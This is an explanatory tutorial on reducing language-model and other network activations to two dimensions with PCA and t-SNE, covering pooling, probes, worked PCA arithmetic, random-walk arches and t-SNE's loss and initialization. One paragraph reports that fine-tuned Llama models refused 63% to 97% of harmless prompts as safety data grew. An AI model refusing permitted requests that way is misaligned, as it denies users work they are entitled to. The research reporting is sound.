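# Plotting neural network activations with PCA and t-SNE

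## What are activation vectors, and why draw them in two dimensions?

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, that later layers work on. To learn what a network has learned, researchers record these vectors for many inputs and look for patterns among them. The vectors often have thousands of dimensions, too many to picture, so a common step is to reduce each one to two numbers and plot it as a point. Most of these plots use one of two methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the data linearly onto the directions in which it varies most. T-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) places the points so that near neighbours among the original vectors stay near each other in the plot.

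### From a prompt to a vector

A language model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each token. The vectors then go through a stack of blocks. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. At each position, each of these layers computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the one it received.

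Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total the residual stream. If x₀ is a token's embedding, and a₁ and m₁ are the outputs of the first block's attention layer and MLP, the residual stream at that token after k blocks is

xₖ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₖ + mₖ)

Many papers call this vector the hidden state. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior, so no single entry is special. A scatter plot of entry 1 against entry 2 would therefore show an arbitrary two-dimensional view, and a useful plot needs a method for finding a better one.

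### One row per input

PCA and t-SNE both start from a table with n rows, one for each input, and d columns, one for each number in a vector. For example, in *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text, 500 comic strips of six panels each and asked about every panel in turn, which makes 3,000 prompts. Taking one vector per prompt at a single layer gives a table of 3,000 rows and 4,096 columns. The model has 36 layers, so there are 36 such tables to choose from.

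The choice of layer can determine whether a plot shows any structure. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injected concepts at one of ten candidate positions, recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, and ran a separate PCA for each layer. In all three model families, the points largely overlapped just below a certain layer, then formed ten separate clusters at that layer, one per position.

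A prompt of 50 tokens has 50 vectors at every layer, so the researcher also has to reduce them to one. Researchers usually use the last token's vector. In the common kind of language model, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) notes that this is also the point where the model commits to a continuation. The main alternatives are mean pooling, which averages over all tokens, and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each column. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that averaging dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry, while taking the maximum preserves it but is sensitive to outliers.

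The evidence on which is best is mixed. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of pooling on 17 concepts, such as academic tone and toxicity, in three models. The score was the probability that a simple classifier ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The best method, which pools over windows of tokens, scored 0.780, against 0.764 for the last token. The gap was wider, between 0.042 and 0.113, on concepts of moderate difficulty. Most of the passages were 300 to 500 tokens long, which probably puts any single position at a disadvantage. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that averaging gained at most 0.015 when the concept was sentiment, and none of the differences was significant. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the last token was unstable across models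 for descriptions of colours. All of these tests used classifiers rather than plots, but both use the same table of activations. The last token seems a sensible choice for studying what a model is about to answer, and an average for studying what a long passage contains.

Activations can also be recorded at different points within a block. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) recorded six vectors per block for each token: the outputs of the two normalisation steps, the attention layer and the MLP, and the residual stream after each of the two additions. For LLaMA-7B, with 32 blocks and 64 texts of 2,048 tokens, this gives about 25 million vectors. They then plotted the attention and MLP outputs from the middle blocks together, using PCA and UMAP, a relative of t-SNE with stronger attraction between neighbours. In both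 GPT-2 and LLaMA, the attention outputs occupied one region and the MLP outputs another. If a table mixes the two kinds of output, the clearest gap in the plot may therefore reflect which component produced each vector rather than anything about the text.

### Why a plane cannot keep all the distances

Three points in a plane can each be at distance 1 from the other two if they form an equilateral triangle. A fourth point in the plane that is equally far from all three must be at the triangle's centre, which is only 1/√3, or about 0.58, from each corner. A plane can therefore hold at most three mutually equidistant points. In three dimensions, the fourth point can rise above the centre until it is at distance 1 from each corner, forming a tetrahedron. Each further dimension allows one more point, so d dimensions allow d + 1 points, and 4,096 dimensions allow 4,097. *Visualizing Data using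 t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) uses the example of 11 equidistant points in ten dimensions to explain why a two-dimensional map cannot preserve all the distances between points.

Suppose a network represents ten topics as ten clusters, all equally far apart. Any two-dimensional plot must place some pairs closer together than others, and a reader may conclude that those topics are related. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) plotted almost exactly this case, with 100 points scattered around each of ten equidistant centres. t-SNE did well and PCA failed, but the arrangement of the clusters relative to each other was meaningless because the centres were equidistant. Li and Mossel also prove that if the data are just four or more equidistant points, with no clusters around them, the best map by t-SNE's own criterion puts every point on the same spot.

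They also give a limit that applies to any method. It concerns points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and mapped into a bounded region of the plane. As the number of points and of dimensions grows, almost every point ends up with a close neighbour in the plane that was not close to it on the sphere.

These plots are worth drawing mainly because real activations are not spread evenly over a sphere. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) observe in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that data in many fields vary along far fewer dimensions than the data table has columns. How much a plot distorts the data therefore has to be measured for each dataset.

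### Linear probes and the idea that concepts are directions

A more direct way to find out whether a layer's activations contain information about some property is to train a classifier to predict the property from them. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed using the simplest kind, a linear classifier. For each class, this linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation vector by a weight and adds up the products, then it compares the totals across classes. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the network's. They suggested thinking of probes as thermometers placed at many points in the model. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error on held-out images fell from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the last.

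However, a probe can separate classes easily in a layer even when the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio also put probes on a small digit-recognition network before any training, and the random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

A probe is trained using labels and all d columns, whereas PCA and t-SNE use no labels and reduce the data to two coordinates. If a straight line separates two classes in a PCA plot, a linear probe can separate the same vectors, because each plotted coordinate is a weighted sum of the original entries. A probe may also separate classes that overlap in the plot, by using a direction the plot leaves out.

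The use of linear probes is based on the linear representation hypothesis, a conjecture that a network encodes each concept as a direction in activation space. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two-number vectors. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5].

If the hypothesis holds, adding a concept to a set of inputs shifts all their points by the same vector. The shift appears as a gap in the plot if the plotted plane lies along it, but barely appears if the plane lies elsewhere. Projecting onto a random plane in 4,096 dimensions typically preserves only about √(2/4096), or 2%, of the shift's length. A plot without a gap is therefore weak evidence that the concept is missing.

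The hypothesis has known problems. Addition ignores order, so under the simple version "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. McCoy and colleagues argue that networks tie each word to its role in the sentence, and they found that vectors built this way could replace a model's own with little change in its behaviour. Ning and colleagues point to other research on features that do not lie along a single direction. It seems best to treat directions as a good working assumption, so a linear picture is reasonable to try but may not show everything.

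### History: from turtle shells to hidden states

PCA dates from the early twentieth century, but the earliest two-dimensional PCA plot that de Bodt and colleagues could find is from 1960. In it, Jolicoeur and Mosimann plotted shell measurements from 48 turtles of a species whose females are larger than the males. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008 and compared it with seven other methods on data that included images of handwritten digits.

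In an early example, *DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013) used t-SNE to plot activations from layers of a network trained to recognise photographs. The points were coloured by broad category, such as indoor or outdoor scenes. The categories formed clusters in a late layer but not in the first layer examined. A classifier trained on the late layer's vectors, with 30 images per class, also reached 86.9% accuracy on a different set of photographs.

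Researchers next mapped the activations of game-playing agents. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded 120,000 game states from an agent that had learned to play Atari games, with 512 activations for each state. They used PCA to reduce the 512 dimensions to 50, ran t-SNE on the result, and built a viewer that showed the game screen for any point the user clicked. By 2018 such maps were common in the field. *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) notes that each map depends on one agent's internal representation, which makes it hard to compare several agents. Its software instead maps the game's memory, which is the same for every agent.

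These plots have become routine for language models. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) includes t-SNE maps of all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one set of problems in several languages, along with PCA and UMAP versions. Points from different languages increasingly mix in the middle layers.

### Two questions to bring to a plot

Statisticians have long defended exploring data by eye. de Bodt and colleagues quote John Tukey, who called the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated", and they report finding clusters of retracted papers that nobody had been looking for in a map of paper abstracts. Critics have compared reading such maps to reading tea leaves.

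Suppose the prompts that led a model to give false answers sit together in a corner of the plot, and you want to see whether a new prompt lands there too. PCA gives you a formula that can place any vector of the right length on the plot, whereas t-SNE gives you only the positions of the points it started with. In a footnote about picking the best map from several runs, van der Maaten and Hinton say that visualisation aims to show the structure in the data at hand, not to generalise to new data.

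The other question is whether the gap exists in the original activations. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) presents PCA and t-SNE plots alongside a linear probe that scores about 0.91 on the same scale as Agarwal's, and treats the t-SNE plot as confirmation that the separation is real. But Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that one cannot always infer the strength of the clustering in the original data from a t-SNE map, so the probe is the better evidence in a case like this.

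## How does PCA make its picture, and what does it leave out?

A PCA plot shows a cloud of activation vectors from the angle at which the cloud looks most spread out. It leaves out differences along the line of sight, as a photograph does. PCA is simple enough to do by hand on a small table of numbers, which makes it easy to see what the plot keeps and loses.

### The algorithm

PCA turns its fitting set, a table of activations with n rows and d columns, into a plot in four steps:

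1. Average each column to get the mean vector μ, and subtract μ from every row.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ. Its diagonal holds the variance of each column, and its other entries measure how strongly two columns rise and fall together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C. These are the directions w that C stretches without turning, so that Cw = λw for some number λ, the eigenvalue. Put the two with the largest eigenvalues into the columns of a matrix W.
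4. Plot each vector x at z = Wᵀ(x − μ).

The eigenvectors are the right directions because the variance of the data along any unit vector w is wᵀCw. This is largest when w is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and the variance there is λ₁. Among the directions at right angles to that one, the largest variance is λ₂, and so on. Lecture slides from NYU (2021) describe the result as an ellipsoid that summarises the shape of the data, with the eigenvectors as its axes.

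The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of all d columns, so the explained variance of a two-dimensional plot is

(λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

De Bodt and colleagues note that no linear projection onto a plane keeps more of the variance than PCA. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so two programs can return mirror images of the same plot.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer had only three numbers per vector, and the fitting set were (7,5,1), (3,1,1), (6,2,1) and (4,4,1). The mean is (5,3,1). After subtracting it, the first two columns each have variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5, while the third column is all zeros. The eigenvectors are

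- w₁ = (1,1,0)/√2, with eigenvalue 4
- w₂ = (1,−1,0)/√2, with eigenvalue 1
- w₃ = (0,0,1), with eigenvalue 0

The total variance is 5, so the first component explains 80% of it and the second explains 20%. The table gives the plotted positions, including that of a new vector, (6,4,4), which was not used to fit the PCA.

| Vector | Minus the mean | Component 1 | Component 2 | Distance from the plane |
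|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7,5,1) | (2,2,0) | 2.83 | 0 | 0 |
| (3,1,1) | (−2,−2,0) | −2.83 | 0 | 0 |
| (6,2,1) | (1,−1,0) | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| (4,4,1) | (−1,1,0) | 0 | −1.41 | 0 |
| New: (6,4,4) | (1,1,3) | 1.41 | 0 | 3 |

The new vector is plotted at (1.41, 0), inside the diamond formed by the original four points, and looks unremarkable there. But its third entry is 4 instead of the 1 shared by the original four, so it lies 3 units off the plane. Its distance from (7,5,1) is 1.41 in the plot, but the true distance is √11, or about 3.32.

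The plot left this out despite explaining 100% of the variance, because explained variance describes only the vectors in the fitting set. If those vectors never vary in some direction, the plot omits that direction, however much later vectors vary along it. We can measure what is missing by converting the plotted point back into a vector, which gives μ + Wz = (6,4,1), 3 units from the original. Anyone who adds new points to a PCA plot can report this distance alongside them.

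### Why a gap means more than an overlap

The plotted plane and the discarded directions are at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem applies to the distance between any two vectors:

(true distance)² = (distance in the plot)² + (distance along the discarded directions)²

The distance in the plot can therefore never exceed the true distance. If two groups are 3 units apart at their closest in the plot, every vector in one group is at least 3 units from every vector in the other. But points that overlap in the plot may be far apart along the discarded directions, like the new vector above. In a PCA plot of 3,450 human genomes, de Bodt and colleagues found that one set of points overlapped with others on the first two components but separated from them on the third. Researchers therefore often plot further pairs of components. Ning and colleagues kept six components of their GPT-2 and LLaMA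 activations and plotted all 15 pairs.

A gap between groups in a PCA plot reflects a real distance between them, but that distance may be small compared with the spread within each group. Suppose two groups are 3 units apart in the plot, while vectors within each group are typically 30 units apart along directions that the plot omits. Vectors from different groups are then typically about √(30² + 3²) ≈ 30.15 units apart, so a vector's nearest neighbour is almost as likely to come from the other group as from its own.

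Rescaling the components breaks the guarantee. Some researchers standardise them, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation so that both axes have variance 1. If the second component has a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap of 0.2 along it becomes 2, which may be wider than the true distance. In the worked example, standardising halves the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, which turns the diamond into a square. The vectors (7,5,1) and (3,1,1) then look as far apart as (6,2,1) and (4,4,1), although they are really twice as far apart.

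Plotting software has a similar effect when it stretches each axis to fill the frame. De Bodt and colleagues recommend giving both axes the same scale in most cases and warn that this is usually not the default.

### How little two components may hold

De Bodt and colleagues used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia into vectors of 768 numbers. The first two principal components held 6.6% of the variance. That is about 25 times what two components would hold if the variance were spread equally across all 768 dimensions, but the PCA plot was a fuzzy cloud. t-SNE and UMAP maps of the same vectors showed clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics, so the vectors contained structure that the PCA plot didn't show. The share of variance in the first two components varies widely between datasets. It was 5.8% for the human genomes, but 49.1% for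 gene activity in mouse brain cells, which de Bodt and colleagues had already reduced to 50 dimensions.

Language model activations can also need many components to capture most of their variance. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, recorded Qwen3-4B's final-layer activations for 150 prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and averaged them over the tokens in each prompt. The first 42 components held 64% of the variance, and the first 119 held 95%. They chose 42 to match the number of features in another analysis. Because 150 points can vary in at most 149 directions, 42 components would probably hold a smaller share of the variance with more prompts.

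Li and colleagues then used the components to predict how harmful people had rated each prompt. A regression on the first 42 components explained 34% of the variance in the ratings, and one that could choose from all 119 explained 39%. Some of the gain may come from having more predictors. Still, PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, which may not match how much those directions matter for a given question.

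Even a high percentage of explained variance doesn't reveal the shape of the data. PCA chooses its directions using only the covariance matrix, and very different shapes can have the same one. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) illustrates this with datasets that share the same principal components, including a single oval cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. The explained variance would be the same for all of them, so seeing how they differ requires looking at the points.

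### When long vectors take over

Variance depends on squared distances, so a few very long vectors can determine the whole plot. Transformers routinely produce such vectors. Ning and colleagues found that in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, the activation vector at the first position in a text is far longer than the others. The large majority of tokens in LLaMA's vocabulary produced a very long vector when they came first, so the cause is not the special marker that starts all of LLaMA's training texts.

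Suppose that one token in every 2,048 lies 100 units from the rest, and that the rest have a total variance of 1. The outliers add about 100²/2,048, or 4.9, to the variance, which is 83% of the new total. The first component then points towards the outliers, and all the other tokens appear as a small blob. Ning and colleagues often left the first position out of their plots for this reason.

Plots of the last token's activations avoid the problem as long as the prompts have more than one token. Plots of activations averaged over all tokens may still have it, because the first token's weight in the average is one divided by the number of tokens. Prompts of different lengths could then spread out along an axis that mostly reflects length.

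Norms, the lengths of the vectors, also grow with depth. Ning and colleagues found that norms increased gradually across the layers of both models, even with the first token excluded, then jumped in the last block. The last few layers therefore dominate a single PCA of all layers. To prevent this, they scaled every vector to length 1 before fitting. The squared distance between two scaled vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the plot shows only differences in direction. A clear progression from layer to layer then appeared in both models.

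Scaling the vectors to the same length discards any information in their norms, and a gap in the plot then guarantees a gap between the scaled vectors but not between the originals. Scaling also stretches vectors near zero to that length, even though their direction may be mostly noise. Ning and colleagues considered this as an explanation for stray points in some of their UMAP maps of LLaMA, but found no near-zero vectors that could account for them. For a single layer, it seems sensible to plot the vectors with and without scaling to see whether the pattern depends on it.

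PCA normally starts by subtracting the mean, and skipping this step also changes the picture. Ning and colleagues skip it to keep the origin in its place. PCA then finds the directions in which the vectors are longest, measured from zero, rather than those in which they differ most from each other. In the worked example, the first component without centring points within two degrees of the mean vector and accounts for 97% of the total squared length. This percentage is almost no guide to how the four vectors differ, and it is not comparable with an ordinary explained variance. When activations share a large offset, an uncentred plot may use one of its two axes to show it.

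### Arches and waves

When the points in a plot follow an order, such as successive layers, tokens or training steps, PCA tends to arrange them in smooth arches and waves. This happens even when the only pattern in the data is that each point lies close to the one before.

The simplest case is a random walk, in which each point equals the previous one plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a walk of n steps in a space with many more than n dimensions. There, random steps are almost exactly at right angles to each other. The inner product of the positions after s steps and after t steps therefore comes almost entirely from the steps they share, and is close to the squared length of a step multiplied by the smaller of s and t. This makes the table of inner products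 nearly the same for every such walk. PCA's coordinates depend only on this table, so the plot is nearly the same too.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein prove that, for long walks, the position at step t on component k is proportional to

(1/k) cos(πkt/n)

and that component k explains a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. This gives 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. Someone who saw 76% explained variance in a plot of activations might conclude that the data were nearly two-dimensional, when a walk with no preferred direction would give the same figure.

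The shape is just as misleading. The first coordinate moves steadily from one side to the other, while the second starts high, falls until the halfway point and then rises again. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, and plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched their formula very closely. De Bodt and colleagues warn of similar curves, or "horseshoes", in multidimensional scaling, whose classical form is equivalent to PCA.

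They were studying plots of a network's weights during training, but the residual stream has a similar form because it is a running total. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions also has far more dimensions than steps. The LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* describes graphs of activations across layers whose curves people had read as two behaviours, one that develops with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers and then fades. A random walk produces both curves. In the post's simulations, a walk in 5 dimensions looked random, but a walk in 500 dimensions followed a clean arc.

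In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a single PCA for each of three Llama models on the last token's residual stream across all layers and prompts. The points formed smooth curves in order of depth, which the researchers took as a sign that transformers build up representations linearly and additively. The curves are weak evidence for anything more specific, because the points would also form a smooth curve in order of depth if each layer's average update pointed in a random direction, and growing norms would spread the later layers outwards.

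Their comparison between models is more informative, because an artefact of the method should affect similar models in similar ways. As they raised the share of safety examples in the fine-tuning data from none to all, the cosine similarity between the third component and its original direction fell from 1.0 to 0.75, and the models' refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 63% to 97%.

Waves can also appear without a random walk. Dyer and Kording describe work by Shinn on signals that are smooth, or that are copies of each other shifted in time, and PCA gives oscillating components for both. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* includes a short derivation for the shifted case. Suppose every neuron in a brain recording follows the same bell-shaped signal z(t), with neuron i responding at strength aᵢ. All the activity then lies along one direction, and PCA finds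 one component. Now let neuron i respond slightly early or late, by a time τᵢ. Its response becomes

aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

The last term follows the slope of the bell, which is positive where the bell rises and negative where it falls. It shows up in PCA as a second, wave-shaped component, even though there is only one signal. The same could happen in a plot across token positions if different entries of the activation vector respond to the same event in the text at positions a few tokens apart.

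Ning and colleagues found similar waves when they averaged GPT-2's activations over texts and layers, which leaves only the differences between token positions. A clear pattern appeared in all 15 pairs of the first six components. Its obvious source is the learned position vector that GPT-2 adds to each token's embedding. But any set of vectors that changes smoothly with position could produce waves, so the plots alone do not show that the model represents position as a wave.

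One way to avoid these mistakes is to use the plot only as an illustration. *Representations in Motion* (2026) includes PCA plots for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on tasks such as lying and spatial reasoning, but uses the full vectors to measure how the activations rotate.

An arch can still contain information. In a comment on *the purposeful drunkard*, one researcher argues that when a process develops in stages, the second component tends to turn at the midpoint of that development, though they had only partly proved this. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses PCA to follow how transformers changed while they trained on a fixed set of regression tasks. With an intermediate number of tasks, the path headed first towards a general solution and then bent towards one that memorises the training tasks. A separate measurement supports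 this turn, as the models' loss on unfamiliar tasks fell and then rose again in the same runs.

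## How does t-SNE decide where each point goes?

t-SNE does not project the data at all. It treats the two plotted coordinates of every vector as unknowns, so a fitting set of 3,000 activation vectors leaves it 6,000 numbers to find. It works out which vectors are near neighbours in the original space, then shifts points around the plane in small steps until near neighbours sit close together.

t-SNE concentrates on neighbours because a two-dimensional plot can't preserve all the distances. De Bodt and colleagues tried multidimensional scaling, which aims to preserve every distance, on their Wikipedia paragraphs and got a fuzzy cloud with no useful structure.

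### Turning distances into affinities

Researchers commonly use PCA to reduce the vectors to 30 or 50 dimensions before running t-SNE, which saves time and removes some noise. Anything PCA discards can't affect the t-SNE plot, and this may be a considerable loss for language model activations.

For each vector xᵢ, t-SNE gives every other vector xⱼ an affinity. This is the probability that xᵢ would pick xⱼ as its neighbour if the chances fell with distance along a bell curve centred on xᵢ:

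p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all vectors except xᵢ, so the affinities in each row add up to 1. The bandwidth σᵢ sets how fast they fall with distance, and it differs from vector to vector. The user chooses a single perplexity for the whole dataset, and the program searches for the σᵢ that gives each row that perplexity:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

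H is the entropy of the row. If k neighbours had equal affinities and all other vectors had zero affinity, the perplexity would be exactly k, so perplexity works as a smooth count of neighbours.

Suppose a vector has only three neighbours, at squared distances 1, 4 and 9. The table gives its affinity to each with a bandwidth of 1 and with a slightly larger one.

| Squared distance | exp(−distance²/2) | Affinity, σ = 1 | Affinity, σ ≈ 1.16 |
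|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| **Perplexity** | | **1.7** | **2.0** |

The third neighbour is three times as far away as the nearest, but its affinity is about 55 times smaller. With σ = 1, the vector's perplexity, or effective number of neighbours, is about 1.7. If the user had asked for a perplexity of 2, the program would have widened the bell curve to a σ of about 1.16, making the affinities more even.

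If all three distances were twice as long, the program would double σ and compute the same affinities. Adding the same constant to every squared distance also leaves the affinities unchanged. A vector in a dense region and one in a sparse region can therefore have identical rows of affinities, so the difference in density is lost before t-SNE places any points.

Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as the typical range for perplexity and describe the results as fairly robust to the choice. Most software now defaults to 30. Kobak's lecture slides, *Data visualization with t-SNE*, add that much smaller values are rarely useful and much larger ones may take too long to compute. A vector in a cluster of ten has only nine neighbours within the cluster, so at perplexity 30 it must also have substantial affinities with vectors outside it. This fits the observation in *openTSNE* (Poličar, Stražar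 and Zupan, 2024) that raising the perplexity improves the overall layout but tends to obscure small clusters. Li and Mossel prove that if the perplexity is at least n − 1, the best map by t-SNE's own criterion puts all n points on one spot. At the default of 30, this applies when fitting 31 vectors or fewer.

Affinities can be lopsided. An isolated vector must pick someone as its neighbour, while hardly any vector would pick it. t-SNE averages the two directions and divides by n, so that the affinities of all pairs add up to 1:

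pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this form because an isolated vector would otherwise have tiny affinities with every other vector, and its position in the map would hardly affect the quantity that t-SNE minimizes. This form gives every vector a total affinity of more than 1/(2n), so an outlier that would dominate a PCA plot may sit inconspicuously next to its nearest neighbours in a t-SNE map.

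### The crowding problem

t-SNE also needs a measure of closeness between points in the plane. Its predecessor, stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), which Hinton and Roweis introduced in 2002, used a bell curve there as well. That runs into what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem.

Suppose vectors evenly fill a ten-dimensional ball of radius 2 around xᵢ. Volume grows with the tenth power of the radius, so only one vector in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, lies within distance 1. If a map shows those close neighbours in a disc of radius 1 and gives every other vector the same amount of room, it needs 1,024 times the area, or a disc of radius 32. Vectors that were at most 2 away from xᵢ are now up to 32 away. SNE pulls each of these overstretched pairs together only slightly, but there are so many that the combined pull crushes the points into the middle of the map and closes the gaps between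 clusters.

t-SNE replaces the bell curve in the plane with a curve that has a much heavier tail, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between two points in the map, their similarity is

qᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / Z, where wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dᵢⱼ²)

and Z is the sum of w over all pairs. The next table compares how far apart two points must be, under each curve, for w to fall to a given fraction of its value for two points on the same spot.

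| Fraction | Distance in SNE (bell curve) | Distance in t-SNE (heavy tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1/100 | 2.1 | 9.9 |

Close pairs sit at similar distances under both curves, but t-SNE can put moderately dissimilar pairs several times further apart without penalty. This relieves crowding and opens gaps between clusters, so the width of a gap depends heavily on the choice of curve.

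### The loss, read as attraction and repulsion

t-SNE looks for positions that make the similarities q match the affinities p. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over all pairs:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This loss penalizes separating near neighbours much more than placing distant points close together. If a pair has p = 0.1 but the map gives it q = 0.001, near neighbours have ended up far apart, and the pair adds 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46, to the loss. If p = 0.001 and q = 0.1, points that were far apart in the original data have ended up close together, and the pair's own term is about −0.005. The loss still rises a little in the second case, because all the q values must add up to 1 and the other pairs get less.

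Substituting the formula for q splits the loss into two parts, plus a constant that depends only on the data:

C = constant + Σ pᵢⱼ log(1 + dᵢⱼ²) + log Z

The sum is smallest when all points coincide, so it pulls points together, in proportion to their affinities. Log Z falls as points move apart, so it pushes them away from each other. Differentiating with respect to the position yᵢ gives the gradient:

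∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ) wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)

At each step, the program moves every point a short way against its gradient. Pairs move closer together when p is larger than q and apart when p is smaller. Van der Maaten and Hinton compare this to a set of springs between the points.

The repulsion between two points depends only on their positions in the map. The original vectors affect only the attraction, which is close to zero for most pairs. For each point, common implementations keep only about three times as many neighbours as the perplexity, or 90 at the default setting, and set all other affinities to exactly zero. It then makes no difference whether two vectors outside each other's neighbourhoods are 50 or 500 units apart.

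A t-SNE map depends mostly on which points are neighbours, and the exact distances between them matter little. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, mapped 70,000 images of handwritten digits twice, once with the usual affinities and once with equal affinities for each image's 15 nearest neighbours. The two maps were almost identical.

### Early exaggeration and the many local minima

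The loss is non-convex and has many local minima, which are arrangements that no small movement of the points can improve. Two halves of a cluster that start on opposite sides of the map may never meet, because the points between them block their path.

To reduce this problem, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied all the affinities by 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, a trick they named early exaggeration. The similarities still add up to 1, so they cannot match the inflated affinities, and the program mainly fits the largest ones. Near neighbours form tight clumps with empty space between them, so the clumps can move past each other into a better arrangement. Current software typically multiplies by 12 for the first 250 steps. After that, the affinities return to normal and the clumps expand. Li and Mossel point out that if the run then converges, exaggeration has affected only which local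 minimum it reached. In their experiments, the layout changed significantly between the end of exaggeration and the end of the run.

A t-SNE run can get stuck in an arrangement of points where the gradient is zero. In *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, Haridas and Murray (2026) show, assuming two conjectures, that data with the symmetry of a ball has infinitely many such arrangements, even when rotated and mirrored copies count as one. Some of these may be unstable, so a real run would not settle in them, but many have features that practitioners see in real maps, such as tears and false clusters. Haridas and Murray also found that a map with a lower loss can be a worse picture of the data, so running t-SNE several times and keeping the map with the lowest loss does not guarantee a faithful one.

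### Why the starting layout matters

Van der Maaten and Hinton started from random positions close to the origin and found that the quality of the map varied little from run to run. But maps of similar quality can have their clusters in quite different places.

Kobak and Linderman (2021) showed this in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*. They sampled 7,000 points from a circle and added a little noise. t-SNE turned the circle into a knot when it started from random positions, but produced a circle when it started from the first two principal components, with all other settings the same.

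They then reran an earlier comparison of t-SNE and UMAP on three datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells. For UMAP, the informed start was Laplacian eigenmaps, a layout computed from the nearest-neighbour graph. The table gives the range of correlations across the three datasets. The middle column compares distances in the map with those in the original data, and the last column compares maps of random subsamples with the map of the full dataset.

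| Method and start | Original distances | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.18–0.36 | 0.06–0.33 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.28–0.66 | 0.92–0.98 |
| UMAP, random | 0.14–0.41 | 0.21–0.24 |
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.30–0.70 | 0.49–0.98 |

In the earlier comparison, UMAP preserved the overall arrangement better than t-SNE. The software had started t-SNE from a random layout and UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps, and Kobak and Linderman attribute the difference entirely to these starting layouts.

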